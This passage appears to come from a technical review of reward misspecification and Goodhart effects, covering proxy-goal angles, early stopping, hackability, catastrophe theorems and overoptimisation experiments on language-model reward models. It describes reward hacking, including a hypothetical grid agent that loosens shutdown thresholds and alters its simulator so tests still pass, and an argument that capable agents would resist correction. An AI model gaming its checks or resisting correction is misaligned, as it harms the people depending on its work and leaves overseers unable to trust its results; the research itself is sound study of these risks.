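The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, where J₁ is the expected proxy reward. On the right, ‖M R₁‖ is the length of the projected proxy arrow. This follows from the angles between the step, the proxy and the goal. If the step is at an angle φ to the proxy and the goal is at an angle θ on the opposite side, the angle between the step and the goal is φ + θ, and the step lowers the goal if that sum exceeds 90°. A step is therefore safe for every goal within an angle θ of the proxy if φ is at most 90° −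 θ.

The theorem as printed allows any θ up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90. At 180 degrees the right side is zero, which would imply that a step that raises the proxy never lowers any goal. But such a step does lower a goal that is the exact opposite of the proxy.

Corollary 1 turns this into a rule for stopping before the first step whose gain per unit of distance is below sin θ · ‖M R₁‖. The proxy arrow in the triangle has length 1, so the threshold there is sin θ. The first stretch gains 1 per unit of distance, so the rule allows it for any θ below 90 degrees. The stretch along the sloping side gains 1/√5 = 0.447.

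- If θ is 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.707 and the rule stops at (2, 1), where the goal x + y is at its peak of 3.
- If θ is 26.6 degrees, the threshold is also 0.447. The rule allows the step, and the worst possible result is a stall.
- If θ is 18.4 degrees, the threshold is 0.316 and training continues to the end, where the goal x + 3y reaches 6.

The corollary is the version to implement, because Karwowski and colleagues' pseudocode has its inequality reversed and would continue while the gain is small and stop when it is large.

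According to the corollary, the stopping point also has the best worst case of any policy on the path. In the triangle, whether this holds depends on the point from which gains are measured. Across all goals with arrows of length 1 within 45 degrees of the proxy, the worst-case gain since the start is +0.35 at the stopping point and −0.35 at the end, so stopping is best. Measured from the corner (0, 0), the worst case is −0.7 at the stopping point and +1.4 at the end, so stopping is a mistake. The second measure also includes how bad the start already was for some of these goals, so measuring from the start better fits the question of whether optimising does harm.

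Karwowski and colleagues also looked for the best policy anywhere in the polytope, not only on the path. Their Proposition 4 shows that the policy with the best worst case is the one that maximises

J₁(π) − κ · ‖η‖ · sin(angle between η and the proxy), with κ = tan θ · ‖M R₁‖.

The first term rewards movement along the proxy, and the second penalises movement sideways. When θ is 45 degrees, the penalty for a unit sideways equals the reward for a unit forward. At 18.4 degrees the penalty is a third as large as the reward, and at 80 degrees it is almost six times as large. Every local maximum of the objective is also a global maximum, so a program that improves the policy until it can't improve it further has found the best one. The best point again depends on where movement is measured from. With θ at 45 degrees and movement measured from the start, the best point in the triangle is (2, 1),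 the same as under the stopping rule. If movement is measured from (0, 0) instead, the best point is the top corner.

### What caution costs

The rule stops as soon as continuing would lower any possible goal, even if it would raise most of them. With θ at 45 degrees, moving along the triangle's sloping side lowers only the goals that lean between 26.6 and 45 degrees to the right, about a fifth of the possible directions. If the true goal is x + 3y, stopping gives 5 while continuing gives 6, and if it is −x + y, stopping gives −1 while continuing gives 2.

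If the possible goals are spread evenly around the proxy, their average points in the proxy's direction, so optimising the proxy further always increases the true reward on average. Stopping early protects against the cases where further optimisation would reduce it. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, where the true reward declined in about one run in five, the early-stopping rule prevented every decline, at an average loss of 10 to 44 per cent of the true reward.

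They also prove a limit on how far a stopped policy can fall short of the best policy for the goal. For rewards of length 1, the limit is the greatest width of the polytope minus the distance travelled times cos θ. In the triangle, when θ is 45 degrees, the limit at the first boundary is 4.1. The actual shortfall there for a goal in the direction of x + y is 0.7, so the limit is rather loose.

The stopping point can also be used to decide when to seek better information about the goal. Karwowski and colleagues propose an algorithm that asks an expensive judge, such as a panel of experts, for a more accurate proxy whenever the next step might do harm. Suppose the judge reveals at (2, 1) that the goal is x + y. Training then reverses direction and moves to the right-hand corner, where the goal's value is 4. Stopping would have left it at 3, and continuing with the old proxy would have lowered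 it to 2. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches the best policy for the goal after finitely many questions, provided the judge's answers become as accurate as needed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's similar remedy replaces the proxy at regular intervals instead.

### What the method needs

The hardest requirement is a reliable upper limit on the angle. If a developer believes θ is 18 degrees when it is really 45, the rule lets training continue to the top corner of the triangle, and the goal ends at 2, as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. A cautious estimate is safe but can make the rule useless. At θ = 80 degrees, the rule permits a deviation of only 10 degrees, so training would probably stop at the first face it met.

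The theory covers processes with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Karwowski and colleagues consider it infeasible to calculate the steepest path exactly, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. They approximate the path with policies that start out random and gradually become less so. For large environments one would also have to estimate the occupancy measure, for instance by running the policy many times, which can be slow and imprecise.

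They expect most training algorithms to follow roughly the steepest path, but they don't prove it. This matters most for the first stretch, where an algorithm that takes another route can lower the goal before it meets any boundary. In the triangle, a step from the start in the direction (−1, 0.5) raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the goal x + y by 0.5. The stopping rule relies less on this assumption because it tests each step, however the algorithm chose it. If the gains along the path don't shrink steadily, the rule may stop at a poor point, but it still prevents a decline.

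### Any mismatch leaves a harmful route

Directions that raise the proxy and lower the goal exist at every interior point unless the projected angle is exactly zero. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a goal hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the goal. Over the set of all policies, every pair is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Hackability only requires that some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the goal, while the work on steepest ascent follows one particular route. For example, the goal x + 3y is hackable in the triangle, yet steepest ascent on the proxy never lowers it.

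Restricting the set of policies can make a proxy unhackable. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, no choice scores higher on the proxy and lower on the goal than another. This is no longer true if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the goal, so switching to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy score to 1 and lowers the goal score to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, and any goal, some useful proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the goal. But considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly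 deterministic, does not help, because both sets still contain a small region in which policies can vary in every direction.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts cases where a policy scores high on the goal but low on the proxy, and an optimiser is unlikely to find such a policy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will probably not stumble on a solution to climate change. *Correlated Proxies* compares policies with a chosen base policy instead of with arbitrary ones, and requires the proxy to correlate with the goal under that base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the condition as follows: such a proxy is hackable if its best policy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the triangle, with proxy y and goal x + y, training from (2, 0.5) meets this condition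 for harm and training from (1, 0.5) does not, though both meet Skalse and colleagues' condition.

### An older angle in economics

Economists had measured the mismatch between a proxy and a goal by an angle well before this work. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version of the model and credits richer versions to others, among them the economist George Baker, who promoted the cosine of this angle as a measure of a bonus scheme's quality in papers of 2000 and 2002. A worker divides effort between two tasks. Each unit of effort adds f₁ or f₂ to the firm's value, and g₁ or g₂ to the measure that determines the bonus. The arrows (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂) play the parts of goal and proxy. Effort costs the worker half the sum of the squared efforts, so the bonus that gives the two sides the most to share is

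b* = (‖f‖ / ‖g‖) · cos θ.

At that bonus, the firm and the worker together get a fraction cos²θ of what a perfect measure would give them. This is 90 per cent at 18.4 degrees, 80 per cent at 26.6 degrees and 50 per cent at 45 degrees. A higher bonus makes them worse off, and at more than twice b* they would do better with no bonus at all. At any angle below 90 degrees, the firm's value keeps rising with the bonus, but above b* the cost of effort rises faster, so the decline does not depend on reaching a boundary. It also happens with a perfect measure if the bonus is too high.

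Gibbons stresses that the angle differs from correlation. A division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle. But a bonus tied to earnings encourages managers to neglect long-term projects, which raise only the share price.

The angle alone doesn't determine how good a measure is in this model either. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, notes that most such models assume all tasks are equally difficult for the worker. He shows that with tasks of unequal difficulty, a risk-averse worker and noisy measures, the best of several equally precise measures may be almost at right angles to the firm's benefit. His formula for the joint gain implies that the best measure gives difficult tasks less weight than their value to the firm alone would justify, because the same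 incentive produces less extra effort on them.

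## Theory: whether very capable optimisers make things worse than doing nothing

The models in the previous sections include several ways a goal can fall below its starting level, but they don't establish that a very capable AI system would push it there. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that such a fall should be expected. In their model, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective tends to do far worse than one that acts at random.

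The claim covers consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. An example is rewarding an agent whenever a patient's cancer disappears, as opposed to training it to copy oncologists. Developers want such objectives so that they can ask for results nobody knows how to achieve.

### Acting at random and optimising the wrong thing

In the model, the designer's goal assigns each possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy that also scores outcomes. It then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

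Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected value of the goal under a policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best expected value of the goal when a fully informed agent optimises a reward that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot maximising the output of an untrained neural network would do all it could to bring about whatever that network happened to score highly, which might make the world unrecognisable.

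They call performance catastrophic if the expected value of the goal is below a threshold between these two baselines. This is stricter than Kwa and colleagues' definition, under which a return to the starting level is already catastrophic. A malicious agent could do worse than the primordial value, but the concern here is an agent indifferent to what people want.

Random behaviour can be safer than competent optimisation. Suppose a robot can bring about 1,000 different outcomes, and only lying on the floor is harmless. If 90 per cent of its possible policies lead to that outcome, a robot that picks a policy at random will usually be harmless. But if the robot competently optimises a reward that gives every outcome a random score, it will be harmless only 0.1 per cent of the time, because lying on the floor is no more likely to score highest than any other outcome.

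The earlier guarantee that independent errors cannot push the goal below its starting level does not apply here, because it assumed that each candidate had its own error. All the policies that end on the floor share a single score, so the harmless outcome has one chance of getting the highest score and the harmful ones have 999.

### How much a safe proxy must contain

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must carry about the designer's preferences if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

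I ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ v).

I is the information in bits, and V is the threshold. v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the goal when an agent optimises an unrelated reward. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v. D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent can bring it about, averaged over the environments that the designer considers possible, and p is the highest of these chances. If p is small, the designer needs a long list of alternatives, because nobody knows in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach.

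In their toy case, every outcome is either safe, with value 1, or unsafe, with value 0. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable, nine policies in ten lead to a safe outcome, and the threshold is 0.5. The contemporary value is then 0.9 and the primordial value is 0.001.

The proof sorts the outcomes at random into a million classes, only one of which turns out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that class. Since the designer does not know which class it will be, the top outcome must be safe in about half of all the classes. Achieving this takes at least

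0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.999) = 4.0 bits per class,

or 4 million bits in total. With less, the agent's expected result is below 0.5, and the designer would have done better with a random policy.

A person's choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million such choices to obtain 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, from human feedback. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be much larger. In their example of an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. Each outcome might take terabytes to specify, and the list of alternatives might need millions or billions of them.

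That estimate confuses the factor D in the bound with the length of a complete description. D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and it can be far smaller. It reaches terabytes only if almost every detail of the record affects whether the outcome is safe. Besides feedback, language models also learn from trillions of words of human writing, much of it about what people want.

### Testing the assumptions

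The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. If we learn that one outcome is safe, we learn nothing about another that differs by a single character in a log file. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and values are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching a group.

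The paper argues that generalisation need not help much. If the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are attainable or unattainable together, a group of outcomes is no easier to reach than any one of its members. If instead a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a chance of one in a million, the agent can reach the group with a probability of 63 per cent, and the requirement falls from 4 million bits to about 6. An agent can rarely determine a log file character by character, but it can often produce some log in which the grid stays up. Generalisation therefore seems likely to reduce the requirement a great deal, though the paper leaves a fuller treatment to later work.

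The designer also has to settle on a proxy before the agent learns anything about the environment. This rules out penalising the agent for departing from what would have happened without it, since that depends on the environment. It also rules out correcting the proxy while the agent works, which Marklund and colleagues consider a promising way to reduce the risk without giving up capability.

Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that has perfect knowledge of its environment and always finds the best policy. Real systems have imperfect knowledge and don't always find the best policy, and most no longer explicitly optimise an objective once training ends. The analysis leaves open when such systems would still behave as if they were optimising one.

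The most important assumption is the gap between the two baselines. The theorem assumes that competent pursuit of an arbitrary objective ends badly, and shows how much information is needed to avoid that. It therefore gives people who doubt that arbitrary objectives are so dangerous no reason to change their minds.

Marklund and colleagues also say that most known examples of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, are benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They argue that the danger comes with greater capability. The grid agent, for example, might be rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. It could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, risking a large blackout, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could rule out that trick once they knew of it, but there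 may be too many others to list in advance.

The benign record could mean that systems have not yet been capable enough, but it could also mean that designers can keep patching objectives as systems improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises another reason that records of failures are hard to interpret, which is that a failure may come from faulty learning or poor execution rather than a bad objective.

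### The right amount of optimisation

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law. The agent now maximises λ times its expected proxy score, minus its KL divergence from a starting mix of the best uninformed policies. A larger λ means more optimisation pressure. The theorem states that some proxy and some λ together beat the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can communicate. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others.

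Light optimisation pressure works because it moves the agent towards policies that score slightly better on the proxy. The goal improves at first whenever the proxy and the goal are positively correlated across the starting policies. In an invented example, one starting policy in a million is a disaster worth −1 that the proxy scores as 1. Half the others are worth 0.6 and half 0.4, and the proxy scores them correctly.

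| Pressure λ | Chance of the disaster | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.59 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.21 |
| 40 | 95% | −0.91 |

The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists for a suitably chosen proxy, but it does not guarantee a large improvement or give a method for finding the right λ. A developer who raised the pressure in steps of 10 would see two improvements and then a collapse.

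### What would have happened anyway

A random policy is an awkward stand-in for doing nothing, because people keep working whether or not anyone deploys an AI system. In November, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore replaced both baselines. The "baseline value" is the expected value of the goal if nobody deploys the agent. The "orthogonal value" is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and has the simplest possible description. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it falls at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. If a robot knocks over a vase, the goal's value drops below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the distance to the orthogonal value.

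Their worked example is a 48-by-48 grid with two randomly placed squares, one that people want to be near and one they want to avoid. Past human effort has already brought the world close to the good square, and without the agent, people would keep moving closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the current position and 3.7 from further progress. The orthogonal value is 0, since an arbitrary square is as likely to be near the bad one as the good one.

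An agent that stopped all further progress would score 4.1, 47 per cent of the way down. Few people would call a standstill half a catastrophe, and Marklund and colleagues concede that no path through the grid is intuitively catastrophic. The definition fits their other example, Minecraft, better, because there the orthogonal value corresponds to a world without the city that players have spent a long time building. The paper offers a way to measure harm but no new argument that capable agents will cause it.

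### From unknown tails to a "plausible default"

The tail theorems for selection support a separate argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong regime is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. The paper claims that nobody can write down everything people want, so any proxy differs from the goal, and that training on limited data adds further differences. Optimisation stays safe only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal, which the paper considers unlikely because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Since nobody can express the goal formally, nobody can know the tails or locate the turning point in advance. The paper concludes that developers need a limit on optimisation.

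Uncertainty about how heavy the error's tail is justifies caution, but it doesn't make a heavy tail likely. Any claim about what is probable has to rest on the unconstrained dimensions, and their number alone is weak evidence. The sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a light-tailed bell curve, but if even one error has a heavy tail, so does the sum, and more dimensions mean more chances of that. However, the goal depends on the same dimensions and may have a heavy tail too.

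Even if an error can grow, optimisation may not favour it. If the proxy ignores air quality, dirtier air doesn't raise the proxy score, so optimisation favours it only if it saves money that can be spent on something the proxy counts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* appeals to such trade-offs, but this is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mechanism, which works whether tails are heavy or light and has its own conditions, such as a lack of slack. The case for harm by default is therefore only as strong as the case that those conditions hold.

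The paper's point about imperfect training partly counts against its conclusion, because a model that does not reach the maximum of its proxy has been optimised less than the theorems assume. The paper lists stopping training early as one source of training error and later proposes it as a way to limit optimisation.

Its claim about the turning point is stronger, but it is about locating that point *in advance*. People can often judge results that they couldn't define, so developers could increase optimisation pressure gradually, measure the goal independently and stop when it declines. That works if the decline is gradual and reversible. The table above shows how abrupt it can be, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that a capable agent would resist correction because it would lower the agent's score. Whether developers would get a usable warning matters more to this dispute than the shape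 of the tails.

### Some bad proxy, or most of them

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked how accurate a proxy must be to rule out the worst result. In one of their examples, an agent sets two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. If a proxy scores the first three correctly but gives the crash a 1, a strong enough optimiser will choose the crash. They prove that in any finite world where no state is perfect, misjudging a single state can be enough to produce the worst result. In a continuous world, a proxy can match human values as closely as one likes almost everywhere and still have a thin spike of high scores at the worst state.

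A proxy that includes everything people care about can still fail if it gives those things the wrong weights. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may put so much less weight on satisfaction than its owner does that it gives up satisfaction entirely.

These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that they have not shown such proxies to be likely. They expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the accuracy requirement is strict. Estimating how likely bad proxies are would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. Cross and colleagues suggest one that favours simple functions, but point out that the estimate would then depend on the language used to define simplicity.

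Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* makes a related criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The theorem guarantees harm only if the attributes missing from the proxy can fall low enough. Otherwise, optimising the proxy may leave the goal above its starting level. Neth also objects that the theorem's main condition excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy can do damage in those cases too.

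### One dangerous level or many

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) define the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the claim that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme ...". They take no position on whether it is true.

The weak version is that every imperfect goal has some level of optimisation that would be fatal, though the level may differ between goals. A stronger claim is that a single level would be fatal for all of them. If the first goal became fatal at 10 nats, the second at 20, the third at 30 and so on without end, only the weak claim would be true. Even if the stronger claim were true, there would be no danger in practice if no system could reach the fatal level. Kovarik and colleagues therefore regard the weak version as something that a sceptic about AI risk could accept. Deciding how far to optimise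 a real system requires a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimisation a given goal can withstand before the results turn bad.

Marklund and colleagues' information bound has the same limitation. It applies to an agent at the limit of capability, while Goldilocks' law applies to an agent under a well-chosen constraint. Neither gives the point between these two cases at which the goal falls below its starting value.

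Kovarik and colleagues doubt that models simple enough to analyse can settle the question. They examine the argument that a powerful agent would cause human extinction because people can't specify their values exactly, a misspecified goal gives the agent reason to take the environment apart for resources, humans need that environment, and the agent can get round any restrictions on it. They compare the problem to a dispute over whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves, which a model with a stationary Moon can't help to settle.

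By the same reasoning, an informative model of the extinction argument cannot use "harm" or "happiness" as predefined labels. It must allow almost everything in it to be dismantled, include outcomes that represent extinction, and give the agent some way around its restrictions, such as working through people or copying itself. Each requirement makes the model more complicated, but a rigorous proof also requires experts to work out the agent's near-optimal strategy, which is easier in a simple model. Experiments might avoid the mathematics, but they could require building the systems whose safety is in question.

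Marklund and colleagues' toy case fails the first requirement because its outcomes are labelled "safe" and "unsafe". The railway junction fails it too. These models therefore cannot test whether human values are hard to specify or whether arbitrary goals wreck the environment. They can show what follows if both are true, which fits Kovarik and colleagues' suggestion that researchers might split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. If the whole question is as hard to model as Kovarik and colleagues suspect, the lack of a rigorous proof that powerful optimisers are dangerous is only weak evidence that they are safe.

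## Experiments: the goal measured as optimisation increases

To plot the goal against optimisation pressure, researchers have to score the goal thousands of times. Some have built small artificial worlds and written the true reward themselves. Others have used a large reward model in place of human judgement, or questions whose answers a program can check. All of these goals are much narrower than what people want from a real system, so a goal score that keeps rising in these experiments is weak evidence that nothing else is getting worse.

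### Small simulated worlds

To measure how often optimising a proxy lowers the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues generated more than a thousand small Markov decision processes. These included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, processes with a cliff that the agent could slip over, trees, and processes with up to 512 states and random links between them. For each process they drew two random reward functions. One served as the goal, and ten mixtures of the two served as proxies, ranging from nearly identical to the goal to quite unrelated to it. They computed the policy for each proxy at 27 levels of optimisation pressure, from almost random behaviour to almost perfect optimisation.

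In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the goal rose and then declined. The total counts each case twice, once for each of two ways of raising the optimisation pressure, which gave similar results. The percentage also depends on the mixture of proxies, and a set with fewer near-copies of the goal would presumably have produced more declines. The average drop was small, about 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 in follow-up runs on randomly linked worlds, whatever the number of states. Proxies further from the goal produced larger drops and earlier peaks, as the geometric explanation predicts, but distance explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in the size of the drop.

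The early-stopping rule prevented all these declines but lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the true reward, and the losses varied widely. In the randomly linked worlds the average loss was 10 per cent but the median was about 0.1 per cent. In the cliff worlds the median loss was above 42 per cent. Even among the runs where the goal would have declined, the researchers' fitted line implies that stopping early improved the result only if the decline exceeded about a fifth of the range from worst to best. The rule was also easy to apply in these worlds, because the researchers had written both rewards and could calculate the angle between them.

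Every run began with a random policy, but Karwowski and colleagues did not report how many runs ended with a lower score than that policy's. The 19.3 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often optimisation does more harm than good.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote imperfect rewards by hand for several elaborate environments, and most of these rewards led agents to exploit them. They also varied how capable the agents were. In some environments, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agents passed a capability threshold, so a developer who had tested only weaker agents would have had no warning.

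### A gold model in place of people

The usual picture of these curves in language models comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human judgements along each whole curve would have cost too much, so the paper uses a fixed reward model, called the gold reward, to stand in for the goal.

Gao and colleagues used the gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. Gold scores are given in standard deviations, with the unoptimised language model's average set to zero.

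Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Proxies did better when they were larger or trained on more data, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues had half expected a larger language model to exploit the proxy sooner, but in the only two sizes they compared, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model gained less because it started out better.

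One example from their samples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", where the proxy had 12 million parameters.

| Candidates | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

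The curve becomes smooth only when averaged over many questions. The last row also shows a weakness of the method, because the right answer is a sponge but the gold model rates a pothole slightly higher. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up captures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the further gap between the gold model and what people want. The proxies also have the same architecture as the gold model, and any errors they share would not appear in the curves.

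### Where the fitted curves return to the start

Gao and colleagues describe the curves with simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in gold score is

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted to each set of runs and differ between the methods. Roughly, α determines how fast the goal improves at first, and β determines how soon further optimisation starts to harm it. Larger proxies have a smaller β.

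Under these formulas, the goal returns to its starting level at a fixed multiple of the distance at which it peaks. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the goal peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain is zero again at d = α/β, twice as far. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the goal peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. The gain is zero again where ln d = α/β. The two logarithms differ by 1, so this distance is e (about 2.72) times the peak distance.

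| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Share of that gain left at twice the peak distance | None | 61% |
| Distance at which the gain is zero again | 2 × peak | 2.72 × peak |
| The same point in KL divergence | 4 × peak | 7.4 × peak |

KL divergence grows so slowly with the number of candidates in best-of-n that quadrupling it takes far more than four times as many candidates. If the gold score peaks at 100 candidates (3.6 nats), it returns to its starting level at about 5 million (14.5 nats). Gao and colleagues' longest run used 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats. On their formula, the gold score could have returned to its starting level within that run only if it had peaked by about 32 candidates. This is most likely to have happened with the smallest proxies, since they peak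 earliest. Gao and colleagues describe a rise followed by a decline, but don't state which runs, if any, ended below zero.

In reinforcement learning, the gap between the goal's peak and its return to the starting level is even wider. If the goal peaks at 10 nats, which OpenAI gave as a typical figure in 2022, the formula predicts that it returns to its starting level at 74 nats. Without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks after 1,000 steps would then lose all its gains by about step 2,700.

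Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This is a real test of extrapolation, but it extended d only from 2.4 to 3.2. Neither formula can hold for every d, because both fall without limit, while the gold model's scores for texts of limited length have a minimum. The formula for reinforcement learning also has an infinite slope at d = 0, which can't be right. The experiment therefore shows the gold score declining from its peak, but the fitted curves predict that it would fall below its starting value only under considerably more optimisation pressure.

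Developers usually refresh the reward model during training by collecting new preferences about the current model's answers. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of this, assuming that α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up. With k rounds, each covering d/k, the total gain is d(α − β ln d + β ln k). The peak is then k times higher and k times further out, and the gain returns to zero at k times the distance. They did not test this result, and they expect it to break down when the rounds become very short.

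"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested a KL penalty, which many developers rely on. In its runs, the penalty acted like early stopping: it made training stop at a smaller divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The paper cautions that this may depend on the training settings.

### How much preference data buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues could not find. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, and looked for the number of candidates at which the gold score peaked. The height of the peak followed a + b√(ln M), where M is the number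 of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants.

This improvement is slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by about 1, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

The form of the law comes from a theoretical limit. If gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

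where K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the bracket reflects the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only a fraction p of those suit the prompt in hand. Choosing the best of m draws from a bell curve gains at most about σ√(2 ln m). Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed divergence should grow in step with ln(pM). Doubling the data would therefore justify about 0.7 nats more optimisation.

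The new law gives the height of the peak but not what happens beyond it, so it changes the earlier picture less than its title suggests. In the theoretical model, the goal never declines. Aouad and colleagues' proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the comparisons, so the optimiser gains as much on the goal, on average, as it does on the proxy. Once the data run out, the goal stops improving. With Gao and colleagues' trained reward models, the gold score peaked and then fell, so the decline must come from the ways in which those models fall short of the ideal estimate. That suggests some of the decline is avoidable, though nobody has shown how much.

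The evidence for the formula has gaps. Each fit uses ten proxies. For the smallest proxies, ln M fits as well as its square root, and using ln M lowers the estimate for the second improvement from 1.2 billion comparisons to 150 million. The fits became somewhat looser when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. The researchers picked from a fixed pool of answers or reweighted it instead of training a language model. This method approximates reinforcement learning but leaves out any problem that arises during training. They also located each peak with the gold model, which a developer doesn't have.

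### Measured tails

These curves do not show why the goal declines. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model would cause such a decline, so in 2024 Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of scores from two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They used the scores because they could not measure the errors without the true values. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. Real systems don't write random tokens, so they also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Light-tailed scores usually, but not always, mean that the errors are light-tailed too.

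The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly like bell curves. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because they skewed slightly to the right and included an outlier, and the usual index of tail weight stayed near 0.2 at the high end but did not settle elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give this case less weight because Llama is a more realistic starting point than random text.

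Random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.2, but Llama would almost never write it. A model that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have moved 13.35 nats from the original, as far as selecting the top one in 600,000 answers, and its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. The search found no sequence of the kind described in the theory of heavy tails, which would raise average reward a lot with little change to the model. However, it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

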